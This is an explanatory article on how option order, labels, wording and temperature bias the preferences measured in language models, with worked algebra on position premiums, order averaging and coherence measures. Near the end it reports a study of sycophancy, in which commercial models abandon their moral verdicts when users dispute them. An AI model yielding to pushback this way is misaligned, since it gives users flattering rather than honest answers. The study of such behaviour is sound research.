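# How option order, labels and wording change the preferences measured in language models

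## How preferences are measured by asking a model to choose

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about what they would prefer. Researchers collect these answers to learn what values training has produced in a model. They usually use a method from psychology and economics, in which they offer the model two options, record which one it picks, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and fit a ranking or a numerical scale to the results. An elicited preference is what the answers indicate the model prefers, whether or not it has inner wants.

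The answers also depend on factors unrelated to the content of the options. They can change with the order of the options, their labels, the wording and language of the question, and the settings the researcher uses to generate the output. A scale fitted to the answers mixes these influences with the preferences, and the two can't be separated using the final numbers alone.

Most studies use a forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two or more options. Developers train models to hedge when asked for a value judgement. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026), a study of which films models favour, defends the forced choice because it gets past this hedging. But a model with no preference between two options must still pick one, so its answer then depends on something other than the options themselves.

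### One measurement, step by step

The best-known template comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It begins, "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world ..." Two lines follow, labelled "Option A" and "Option B", each with a short outcome, such as the prompt's reader receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The last line instructs the model to respond with only "A" or "B".

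The model reads this as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Only the scores of "A" and "B" matter here. A standard rule, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If we write *u* for a logit and leave out the small share that goes to other tokens, the rule is

$$P(\text{A})=\frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{e^{u_A/\tau}+e^{u_B/\tau}}$$

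where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output nearly deterministic at 0 and more varied as it rises. Suppose "A" scores one point more than "B". At temperature 1 the model answers "A" 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and near 0 practically always. The natural unit for such gaps is the log-odds, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), which at temperature 1 equals the difference between the two logits. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 1 means 73 to 27, 2 means 88 to 12, and 3 means 95 to 5.

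A random draw with these probabilities then produces one letter. One letter is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the question. Ten repetitions still leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true split is even. If a model's weights are public, researchers can skip the sampling and read the logits from a single pass. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do this for open models and use repeated sampling for closed ones.

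They also prove that the softmax rule is mathematically equivalent to a standard model of human choice, in which a person adds random noise from a particular distribution to the value of each option and picks the one with the larger total. On that reading, the logits are the model's utilities and can be inspected directly, unlike a person's. But a logit is the score for the letter "A" in one particular prompt, and nobody can tell from a single prompt how much of that score came from the kayak, how much from the letter, and how much from being listed first.

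### From choices to a scale

The answers are tallied in a table that shows how often each option was chosen over each of the others. Statistical methods for such tables date from the 1920s and were meant for human judges. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) analyses a survey that paired six foreign universities in every possible way and asked 303 students in Vienna which of each pair they would rather attend for a semester. The students could also state no preference, and Cattelan's simplest analysis splits the no-preference answers evenly between the two universities.

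| Pair | Chose first | No preference | Chose second | Share for first | Share the fitted scale predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London – Paris | 186 | 26 | 91 | 66% | 66% |
| London – Milan | 221 | 26 | 56 | 77% | 77% |
| Milan – St. Gallen | 135 | 28 | 140 | 49% | 47% |
| London – Stockholm | 250 | 19 | 34 | 86% | 84% |

The predictions come from one number per university: 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris, 0.33 for both Barcelona and St. Gallen, 0.24 for Milan and 0 for Stockholm. These six numbers summarize fifteen comparisons with little loss of accuracy in these four rows.

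Two formulas do most of this work. Both are random utility models, in which each choice compares fixed values plus random noise. In the Thurstone model, from 1927, the noise follows the bell curve:

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, with 0.5 at distance zero. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses a slightly different curve and needs only one number *s* per option:

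$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

This has the same form as the softmax, and the log-odds of choosing *x* equal the difference between the two fitted values, called the utility gap. The choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models matters little in practice. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes their estimates as nearly identical when Thurstone's σ is the same for every option. It also notes that statisticians extended Bradley–Terry to handle order effects long ago.

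Only differences between values on such a scale are meaningful, because the scale has no zero. Cattelan points out that two judges could give identical answers even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A high fitted utility therefore shows only that an outcome ranks above others in the set.

Researchers disagree about whether a single scale fits at all. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items, in each of four sets that ranged from city populations to moral dilemmas. They varied the order, wording and labels throughout. They tested a rule that follows from random utility models in which every option has the same kind of noise: if *x* is usually chosen over *y* and *y* over *z*, then *x* must be chosen over *z* at least as often as in either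 of those comparisons. The language models broke this rule more than sampling error can explain, even when the analysis held wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues think such a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself.

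The result is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it may seem, because that study uses a Thurstone model in which σ can differ between outcomes, and such a model can also break the rule. However, such a model can produce a contradiction like the athlete's only through sampling error.

### Measures of coherence

Coherence is how well a model's choices fit a single ranking or utility scale. Studies of language models mostly report it as a cycle rate, average confidence, or the fitted scale's accuracy on pairs left out of the fit.

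A triad is a set of three options, and it is cyclic if the choices between them contradict each other, as when a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so choosing by coin flip makes a quarter of triads cyclic on average. With many options, that is close to the highest share possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every pair has an answer, the maximum falls towards a quarter as the number of options grows, and is 25.2% for 500 options.

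Some sets of options produce fewer cycles than others. In simulations of a Bradley–Terry chooser with evenly spaced options, Pokharel and colleagues find that nearly all cycles involve close neighbours on the scale. As more options are added at the same spacing, the share of cyclic triads shrinks towards zero, although the chooser is as noisy as before. (In three small open models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients, the rate stayed roughly constant.) So a cycle rate needs a better baseline than coin flips. Jee and Shaw supply one by simulating a noisy chooser with each model's own fitted utilities. In these simulations, 16.1–19.9% of triads were cyclic, compared with 3.8–12.7% for the eight real models at temperature 0.

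Few cycles do not prove that the model chose based on the content of the options. If a study always lists its two options alphabetically and the model always answers "A", the choices form a perfect alphabetical ranking with no cycles.

Confidence is the share of repeated answers that go to the more frequently chosen option in a pair, averaged over pairs, and it ranges from 50% to 100%. *Utility Engineering* repeats each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" for a pair scores 50% on it. Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising confidence as a sign that a model has preferences on more comparisons, but they concede that a model could choose decisively within each pair while its choices across pairs were random.

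To measure held-out accuracy, researchers fit utilities to some of the pairs and use them to predict the majority choice in the others. Random guessing would get about half right. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the Thurstone fit of Mazeika and colleagues, required more than 85%, and all 28 of its fits passed. Jee and Shaw report a lower 69–83% for films, but they deliberately asked many of their questions about closely matched films, where prediction is hardest. Their figures are 82–90% of the highest accuracy possible given how inconsistently each model answers repeated questions.

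### "Utility Engineering" and its result

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published their study in February 2025. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models (18 with open weights and 5 proprietary) to choose between two outcomes at a time. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the counts, which is called order averaging.

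Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would have taken about 2.5 million queries, so the team sampled pairs instead. It started with a random set, fitted the Thurstone model, and then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities or few comparisons so far.

All the coherence measures improved with the model's general ability, which the study measures by its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models were more confident, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The probability that a random triad formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that these are values in a meaningful sense rather than repetitions of the training text. They also use the fitted utilities to calculate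 exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good have the same utility as one unit of another. The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The effects of order, labels and wording have to be compared with this coherence. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triads, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a rate under 1%. However, the options included both an asteroid strike and a free kayak, so any chooser with a rough sense of good and bad would order many of the triads without a cycle. The team also pooled answers from the two option orders before fitting its scales, so the headline results do not show how often an individual answer flipped when the options were swapped.

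The protocol is still in use, although the models in the study are now old. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) used a bank of 500 items and a Thurstone fit, with 12,500 comparisons per model. It showed the options in random order and took its probabilities from the model's next-token scores.

### Five things that should not matter

If an answer reflects only the two options, five features of the measurement should leave the preference unchanged.

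An order effect is any change in the chosen option that comes from swapping the two options. Position bias is a tendency to choose whichever option is in a given place, such as first, and label bias is a tendency to choose a given label, such as "A", wherever it appears. The usual template always puts "A" first, so swapping the options while leaving the labels in place cannot separate the two biases. Buchanan and Foster test for such bias directly by describing the same investment portfolio under both labels. An unbiased model should give each label half the probability.

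Changes in wording need more careful interpretation. A paraphrase keeps a question's meaning and should not change the model's answer, but a change in framing alters the emphasis or implied context, so a different answer may be reasonable. Translating the question into another language should not change the answer either, provided the translation is faithful.

Unlike the other factors, temperature is supposed to change how often a model chooses each option. Raising it brings every split closer to even. But the softmax divides the gap between two logits by the temperature, which cannot reverse the gap, so for single-letter answers the model should favour the same option at every setting.

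People also fall short of this standard. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) notes that respondents to Pew Research Center opinion polls are sensitive to the order of the answer options. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), surveys of people more often find a bias towards later options than towards earlier ones, and the effects are generally modest. The order of questions matters a little too. In a Facebook survey that *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analysed, moving a question from the start to the end usually shifted answers by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers who study people therefore counterbalance, giving each option each position equally often. Mazeika and colleagues cite these human order effects as their reason for asking every question with the options in both orders.

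## What a position premium does to choices, and what averaging does to it

Asking every question in both orders puts each option in the favoured position equally often, but it does not recover the answers the model would have given if position had no influence. The size of the difference depends mostly on how the researcher combines the two orders, and a little algebra shows why. Much of that algebra comes from recent work on LLM judges, which are language models that developers use to pick the better of two texts. It also applies to preference questions because they involve the same kind of choice.

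### The premium and the gap

The simplest model of an order effect adds two numbers. One is the utility gap *g*, the value of option *x* minus the value of option *y*. The other is the position premium *b*, the log-odds that an option gains by standing first (a negative *b* means that the model favours second place). The log-odds of answering "A" are then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\begin{cases} b+g & \text{when } x \text{ is listed first}\\ b-g & \text{when } y \text{ is listed first}\end{cases}$$

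Buchanan and Foster use this form for their investment portfolios, with a constant for the first position and a second term that depends on the differences in return and risk. The constant also includes any bias towards the letter "A", because option A always comes first in their prompt.

When the two options are identical, the utility gap is zero and the premium alone determines how the answers split. A model with no premium and a utility gap of the same size would split its answers in the same proportions, so asking one question in only one order cannot separate a premium from a preference.

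If the gap is 1 and the premium is 3, the log-odds of "A" are 4 when *x* is first, and the model chooses *x* 98.2% of the time. When *y* is first, the log-odds of "A" are 2, but "A" now means *y*, so the model chooses *x* only 11.9% of the time. Without the premium, it would choose *x* 73.1% of the time in either order.

### Recovering the gap

The premium has the same sign in both orders, while the gap changes sign. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first therefore cancels the premium, and half the difference is the gap:

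$$g=\tfrac12\big[(b+g)-(b-g)\big]$$

In the example, half the difference is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Half the sum is the premium, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Buchanan and Foster take the half-difference for each of their pairs before they test whether a model's choices are transitive.

The same idea works for longer lists. The method in the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) rotates the list until every option has appeared in every position once, then averages each option's log probabilities. If each logit is the sum of a value for the option and a value for the position, the position values add up to the same total for every option, so they don't affect how the options compare.

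The correction needs log-odds, which a researcher can read directly from an open model. A closed model may return only letters, so the log-odds have to be estimated from repeated answers. In the example, *x* wins all ten repetitions about 83% of the time when it is listed first, and the log-odds estimated from ten wins and no losses are infinite. The usual solution is to fit a Bradley–Terry model with an added position term to all the pairs at once, so that pairs with mixed answers help estimate the premium for the rest.

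The design determines whether the data can separate the premium from the values. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with language models, states that a design with only one order cannot identify the position effect. This is true of a single pair, but *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that one order can be enough for a set of pairs. If *x*, *y* and *z* always appear in that order, adding the log-odds of *x* over *y* to those of *y* over *z* and subtracting those of *x* over *z* cancels the values and leaves one premium.

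But in some designs the premium cancels along with the values. Suppose a study only pairs lives saved with sums of money, and always lists the lives first. Any loop of comparisons then moves from the first option to the second as often as from the second to the first, so a premium of 3 can't be distinguished from three extra units of value on every outcome that saves lives. Asking each pair in both orders is safer, because each pair then gives its own estimate of the premium.

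### Averaging the probabilities instead

Preference studies normally average choice frequencies across the two orders, not log-odds. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, write that averaging the two probabilities "eliminates positional bias". It does remove the tilt towards one position, so identical options come out at 50% and the shares of *x* and *y* always sum to one. In the example, though, averaging preserves the direction of the preference but loses most of its strength. The average of 98.2% and 11.9% is 55.1%, where an unbiased model would show 73.1%.

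The table gives the averaged share for the preferred option at temperature 1.

| Premium | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 84.2% | 93.1% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 75.0% |

Cai and colleagues prove the general result. If *p* is the share without a premium and *p̄* is the averaged share, then

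$$\bar p-\tfrac12=\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\frac{1-t^2}{1-u^2t^2},\qquad t=\tanh\frac b2,\quad u=\tanh\frac g2$$

When there is a premium and a preference, the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the average moves towards an even split without crossing it. The quantity *t* is the probability that the model picks the first of two equally good options, minus the probability that it picks the second.

For close pairs *u* is almost zero, and the fraction shrinks to 1 − *t*². *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this factor for the slope of the averaged log-odds, which measures how strongly the answers respond to a small difference in quality. A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has *t* = 0.8, so its averaged answers keep only 36% of the sensitivity they would have without the premium. Small premiums do little damage because the loss grows roughly with the square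 of the premium. At a premium of 0.5, the loss is about 6%. Showing each question in one randomly chosen order gives the same expected result as showing both, so randomizing does not avoid the loss either.

Averaging over the two orders shrinks large preference gaps proportionally less than small ones. On the log-odds scale, the loss for large gaps levels off at the logarithm of cosh *b*, where *b* is the position premium. For a premium of 3, this is about 2.3. A gap of 8 then appears as 5.7 and a gap of 1 as 0.2, so a ratio of 8 to 1 becomes 28 to 1.

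Because this compression is uneven, averaged choices no longer fit a single Bradley–Terry scale exactly, even if the model's own values do. Take three options with utilities 0, 2 and 4, and a premium of 3. The averaged share choosing the higher-utility option is 63.1% in each neighbouring pair and 86.5% in the outer pair, but a scale that fits the neighbouring pairs predicts only 74.5% for the outer pair. Cai and colleagues prove that some mismatch arises for almost any set of values once there is a premium and the comparisons include a triad. They also note that the best-fitting scale may still come close, because over a limited range of gaps the compression acts much like a change of units.

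A position premium affects some coherence measures more than others. Cycle rates and held-out accuracy depend on which option wins the majority, and with enough repetitions, averaging over both orders doesn't change the winner. Confidence depends on the size of the majority, which shrinks as the premium grows. Mazeika and colleagues found higher confidence in more capable models, but this could come from wider utility gaps or from smaller premiums. With the gap fixed at 1, cutting the premium from 3 to 1 raises confidence from 55% to 69%.

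The averaged share is still the right number for predicting how often the model will choose *x* when the two options appear in random order. If the additive model holds, it also gives the correct point of indifference, which a researcher can find by varying an amount of money until the averaged answers split evenly between the money and some other good.

### When the premium varies

A larger gap always gives a larger averaged share when every pair has the same premium, but the ranking of strengths can reverse when premiums differ between pairs. In the table, a gap of 1 under a premium of 2 averages 61.1%, while a gap of 2 under a premium of 4 averages 55.8%.

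These two cells are enough to imitate a deeper inconsistency. Give *x*, *y* and *z* the utilities 2, 1 and 0, with a premium of 2 between neighbours and 4 between *x* and *z*. The averaged answers favour *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* by 61.1%, but *x* over *z* by just 55.8%. This breaks the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, that the outer pair must be at least as decisive as either inner one, even though the chooser has a single fixed ranking. (Their violations also appeared with the order held fixed, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.)

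Smaller variations may not harm the fitted values. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits a single shared premium to comparisons in random order, and shows that a separate premium for each item would barely change the scores. Each item stands first about as often as second, so errors in its premium push its score up about as often as down, and their net effect shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues reach a compatible result for fits that leave out position. Balanced orders remove the part of the error that is proportional to the premium, but not the part that depends on its square. At premiums of 2 and 4, the squared part dominates.

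Premiums vary in practice. Buchanan and Foster estimate an average premium of +0.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B on one set of portfolio pairs and, with the same prompt, about −1.0 on randomly drawn pairs. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the model favoured the second of two statements by 3.6 percentage points in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in another. But swapping the order changed the winner about equally often in both studies (8.8% and 8.5% of pairs).

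The half-difference tolerates this sort of variation, because it only requires the premium to be the same in both orders of the same pair. It is biased if the premium depends on which option comes first. Suppose that *x* gains 4 from being first and *y* gains only 2. The half-difference is then *g* + 1, so *x* looks one unit better than it is. The two answers can't reveal this error, because any two measurements can be solved for one gap and one premium. With more pairs, we can partially check for it by testing whether the corrected gaps from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z* add up to the corrected gap from *x* to *z*. But if each option has its own premium that stays the same in every comparison, the errors add up just as utility gaps do, and the check still passes.

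There is reason to expect some failure of this kind. The *AnyJev Technical Report* calls the additive model an approximation. It notes that the options attend to one another inside the prompt, and that rotating a list does not control for which options are next to each other. The additive model also fails if a language model sometimes follows position alone and sometimes content alone. Liu and colleagues mention factorBT, an earlier method for human crowd workers that assumes such a mixture. Suppose the language model automatically picks the first option half the time, and a gap of 1 decides the rest. It then chooses *x* 86.6% of the time when *x* is first and 36.6% when *x* is second, and the half-difference gives a gap of 0.66 instead of 1.

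### Temperature rescales both, and zero turns gaps into ties

At temperature τ, the log-odds of "A" become (*b* + *g*)/τ in one order and (*b* − *g*)/τ in the other, so the gap and the premium shrink or grow together and their ratio stays the same. No temperature setting can remove a position bias. Here is the earlier example, a gap of 1 and a premium of 3, at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Chooses *x* when first | Chooses *x* when second | Average | With no premium |
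|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 50.9% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 37.8% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Within each order, a higher temperature always brings the split closer to even. The average of the two orders first climbs from 50% to a peak near temperature 2, because the extra randomness weakens the effect of position enough for some of the preference to show, and then falls back. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get cleaner answers will therefore see less of this preference in the average. The half-difference, multiplied by τ, gives a gap of 1 at every temperature above zero.

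At temperature 0 the model answers with the higher-scoring letter, so averaging over the two orders gives the preferred option either 50% or 100%. If the gap between the options is smaller than the premium, the model answers "A" in both orders and the average is 50%. If the gap is larger, the model picks the preferred option both times and the average is 100%.

With utilities 0, 2 and 4 and a premium of 3, each option ties with its neighbour, yet the top option beats the bottom one every time. This violates the assumption in standard utility theory that someone indifferent between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z* is also indifferent between *x* and *z*. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption for human choosers. He showed that preferences of this form, which he named semiorders, are equivalent to a utility scale with a just noticeable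 difference, a threshold below which the chooser does not notice a change in utility. In a language model at temperature 0, the premium acts as the threshold. The difference is that the model's logits do reflect the gap of 2 between neighbours, but the premium outweighs it.

Ties of this sort remove information about how far apart the options are. Utilities of 0, 2.9 and 3.1 would give the same answers as 0, 2 and 4. The order is easier to recover, because options can be compared indirectly, through other options. In the three-option example, the top option wins 75% of its averaged comparisons, the middle one 50% and the bottom one 25%, so the ranking is correct even though both neighbouring pairs tied. But if the best and worst options are less than one premium apart, every pair ties and no ranking appears.

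### How position can produce coherence

A model that always answers "A" gives a perfect ranking if the study lists its items in a fixed order, as the alphabetical example showed. It also scores 100% on confidence and on held-out accuracy. If the list runs from good outcomes to bad ones, the ranking will look like a sensible set of values.

The habit need not be absolute. Suppose a model has no preferences and picks the first option with probability *p*, and the study asks about each pair once, always in list order. Three items form a cycle in two ways, with probabilities *p*²(1 − *p*) and *p*(1 − *p*)². These add up to

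$$P(\text{cycle})=p(1-p)$$

The share of cyclic triples is 25% with no premium, 19.7% with a premium of 1, 4.5% with a premium of 3, and 1% with a premium of about 4.6. If a study takes the majority choice over many repetitions, even a slight premium will remove nearly all cycles.

A position premium can make an indifferent model look perfectly coherent when the order is fixed, but random order can make even a coherent model look erratic. If a model always picks the first option, each choice depends on the researcher's coin flip, and a quarter of triads are cyclic on average. A model with consistent values can also produce cycles. With utilities of 0, 2 and 4, a premium of 3 and temperature 0, the model picks whichever option is listed first in the two neighbouring pairs, so one arrangement in four produces a cycle.

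If pairs are shown only in list order, a model that always picks the first option appears to have consistent preferences. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this, because every comparison by such a model becomes a tie. Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders before fitting, so list order cannot explain the cycle rate below 1% in *Utility Engineering*. Studies that ask in one fixed order can't rule out this explanation in the same way.

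A low cycle rate also doesn't show that a model is safe from exploitation through trades, which is the practical assurance economists look for in it. *Order dependence in preference elicitation* (MacIver, 2014) gives one argument for the axioms behind utility functions: someone who violates them can lose unlimited money through a series of trades. An always-first model shows no cycles when the list order is fixed, but anyone who can choose the order can get it to trade *x* for *y* and back again, charging a fee each time.

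### What an average near 50% can mean

Three quite different models give almost the same averaged result for a pair of options at temperature 1:

| Model | Gap | Premium | Chooses *x* when first | Chooses *x* when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Positional habit | 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| Weak preference under a strong premium | 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

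Reporting the two orders separately is enough to identify the coin flip. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, does something similar by listing the pairs on which a judge's verdict changes with the order. It argues that the judge cannot resolve these pairs and that an average would hide this. The additive model supports the second claim more than the first, because a verdict that flips with the order may mean either that the judge prefers neither option and position breaks the tie, or that it prefers one and position distorts the choice. At temperature 0, the last two models in the table give identical answers, however often the researcher repeats the question.

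At temperature 1 the difference exists but is tiny. A researcher would need about 900 repetitions in each order before the 50.3% was two standard errors from 50%, and the standard protocol uses ten. Reading the logits distinguishes the two cases in two passes, one for each order. The log-odds of "A" are 6 in both orders for the positional habit, and 7 in one order and 5 in the other for the weak preference.

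Letting the chooser declare a tie is another way to get at the difference, and statisticians have had a formula for it since the 1970s. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, uses it for judgements of "A", "B" or "tie". With *x* first, and *v* for the strength of an option, the three answers occur in the proportions

$$P(x):P(\text{tie}):P(y)\;=\;v_x e^{b}\;:\;\nu\sqrt{v_x v_y e^{b}}\;:\;v_y$$

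Here ν measures how readily the chooser declares a tie, separately from the premium *b*. A forced choice allows no ties, so it provides no estimate of ν, and a model that is indifferent must still choose "A" or "B".

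## Experiments that swap the order of the options

The simplest test for an order effect is to ask the same question twice with the options swapped. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 30 models, which chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Nine in ten prompts gave a time horizon between one month and 50 years and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit by then. The rest gave no horizon. Three sums, eight descriptions of the situation and two styles of label made 48 versions of the question at each horizon. Every model answered each version once with the short-term option first and once with it second.

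Order stability is the share of these pairs in which the model chose the same option both times. Here it is for four of the models:

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 31% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
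| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 73% | 98% |

A model that ignored position would choose the same option in both orders at least 50% of the time on average, even if it chose at random, so scores well below that indicate a position effect. The three cells under 10% are all for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, which picked the first option in nearly every prompt with a horizon of one to five years. At two years, it reversed its choice in all 48 pairs, which a model that was merely unsure would not have done. Averaged over both orders, it chose the long-term option 47–53% of the time, so the averages alone would make it look indifferent.

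These are also the horizons at which the question has a right answer, because only the $20,000 arrives in time. Either the model failed to infer this or the position of the options overrode it, and we can't determine which from the answers alone. The same model was 92% stable with no horizon, when it nearly always chose to wait for the larger sum.

Two of Anthropic's smaller models show the opposite pattern. With horizons of one to five years, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the $20,000, in either order. With no horizon, Haiku chose to wait in 100% of prompts when waiting was the second option and 23% when it was the first, and Sonnet did so in 94% and 17%. Each model must therefore have changed its answer in at least 77% of pairs, but their overall rates of choosing to wait, 62% and 55%, could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting.

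Across the 30 models, order bias peaks at one to five years in most model families. In the Claude family it peaks at 20 and 50 years, although Opus 4.7 stays at 98% there.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" while keeping the order fixed. Most models gave nearly identical answers with both sets of labels at horizons of six months and ten years, but several families were less stable in between. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the label style made almost no difference, while swapping the order moved the share of long-term choices by up to 100 percentage points. But "a" and "x" both mark the first option, so this test only rules out a bias toward particular letters.

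### Three measures of the same answers

Studies report order effects using different measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the chosen option changes when the order does. It equals 100% minus order stability. The first-choice rate is the share of all answers that go to the first-listed option. When two options are shown in both orders, this rate is 50% if position has no effect. The signed bias is how many percentage points more often an option is chosen when it is listed first than when it is listed second. It is negative if the model favours the second position.

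Suppose three models each answer 100 questions in both orders:

| | Same option both times | First-listed both times | Second-listed both times | Flip rate | First-choice rate | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 60% | +20 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Model 3 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 60% | +20 |

Models 1 and 2 look alike on flip rate. Models 1 and 3 look alike on the other two measures, although Model 3 changes its answer four times as often. (With two options, the signed bias is always twice the distance between the first-choice rate and 50%, so these two measures carry the same information.)

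The signed bias equals the flip rate multiplied by how lopsided the flips are. All of Model 1's flips favour first place, so its bias is 20% × 100% = 20%. Of Model 3's 80 flips, 50 favour first place and 30 favour second. The difference is 25% of the flips, so its bias is also 20% (80% × 25%). *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a general version for any number of options, provided every option appears in every position equally often. A signed bias therefore cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be far smaller.

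A flip rate also includes randomness. A model that picks between two options at random has a flip rate of 50% and a signed bias of zero. *Maya a1* (2026), which tests 951 multiple-choice questions, notes that the minimum flip rate on ambiguous items is above zero. The paper counts a question as flipped if the answer changes under at least one reordering, so testing more orders can raise this rate but not lower it.

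Surveys of people rarely show anyone the same pair twice, so they usually give a first-choice rate but no flip rate. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared proposals for regulating AI and chose the first option in 55.8% of 128,151 comparisons, a signed bias of +11.6 points. Haiku and Sonnet had a much larger bias toward the second option, at −77 points with no horizon.

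### Studies that find small effects

Position bias became a standard concern in 2023 and 2024, when Zheng et al. and Wang et al. reported it in models that judge which of two answers is better. Researchers now routinely control for order, and many of the available measurements come from checks in studies of other topics.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) study how readily 11 commercial models give way when a user disputes their answers. They mainly use 240 short first-person accounts, which the models judge morally wrong or morally acceptable. Before applying any pressure, they asked each model about each account 21 times with the two verdicts in one order and 12 times in the other. The models favoured the first-listed verdict by only 2.1 percentage points, and 82.7% of model-account pairs produced the same verdict in all 33 answers. Order had no visible effect on those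 pairs, so if the 2.1 points are an average over all pairs, the lean in the remaining 17.3% is about 12 points.

Huang and Zhang found larger effects when they asked the models to answer again. The order of the options within this second request had a statistically clear effect in 20 of 90 tests, mostly in OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. When gpt-5-mini replied freely and ended with a verdict, it leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option. It leaned towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no, and by 12.9 points when it had to choose between lettered verdicts. The average of the three results is 6.8 points towards the last-listed option, which hides the opposite lean in the free replies and understates the lean in the other two formats.

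The team also replayed 60 accounts per model with the order of the options in the original question reversed and the model's earlier answer left in place. No statistically clear effect exceeded 8.5 points, and for OpenAI's gpt-6-astra the effect was zero. That result is weak evidence of how gpt-6-astra would answer a fresh question, because the model could see its earlier answer, and in the main experiment it abandoned such an answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

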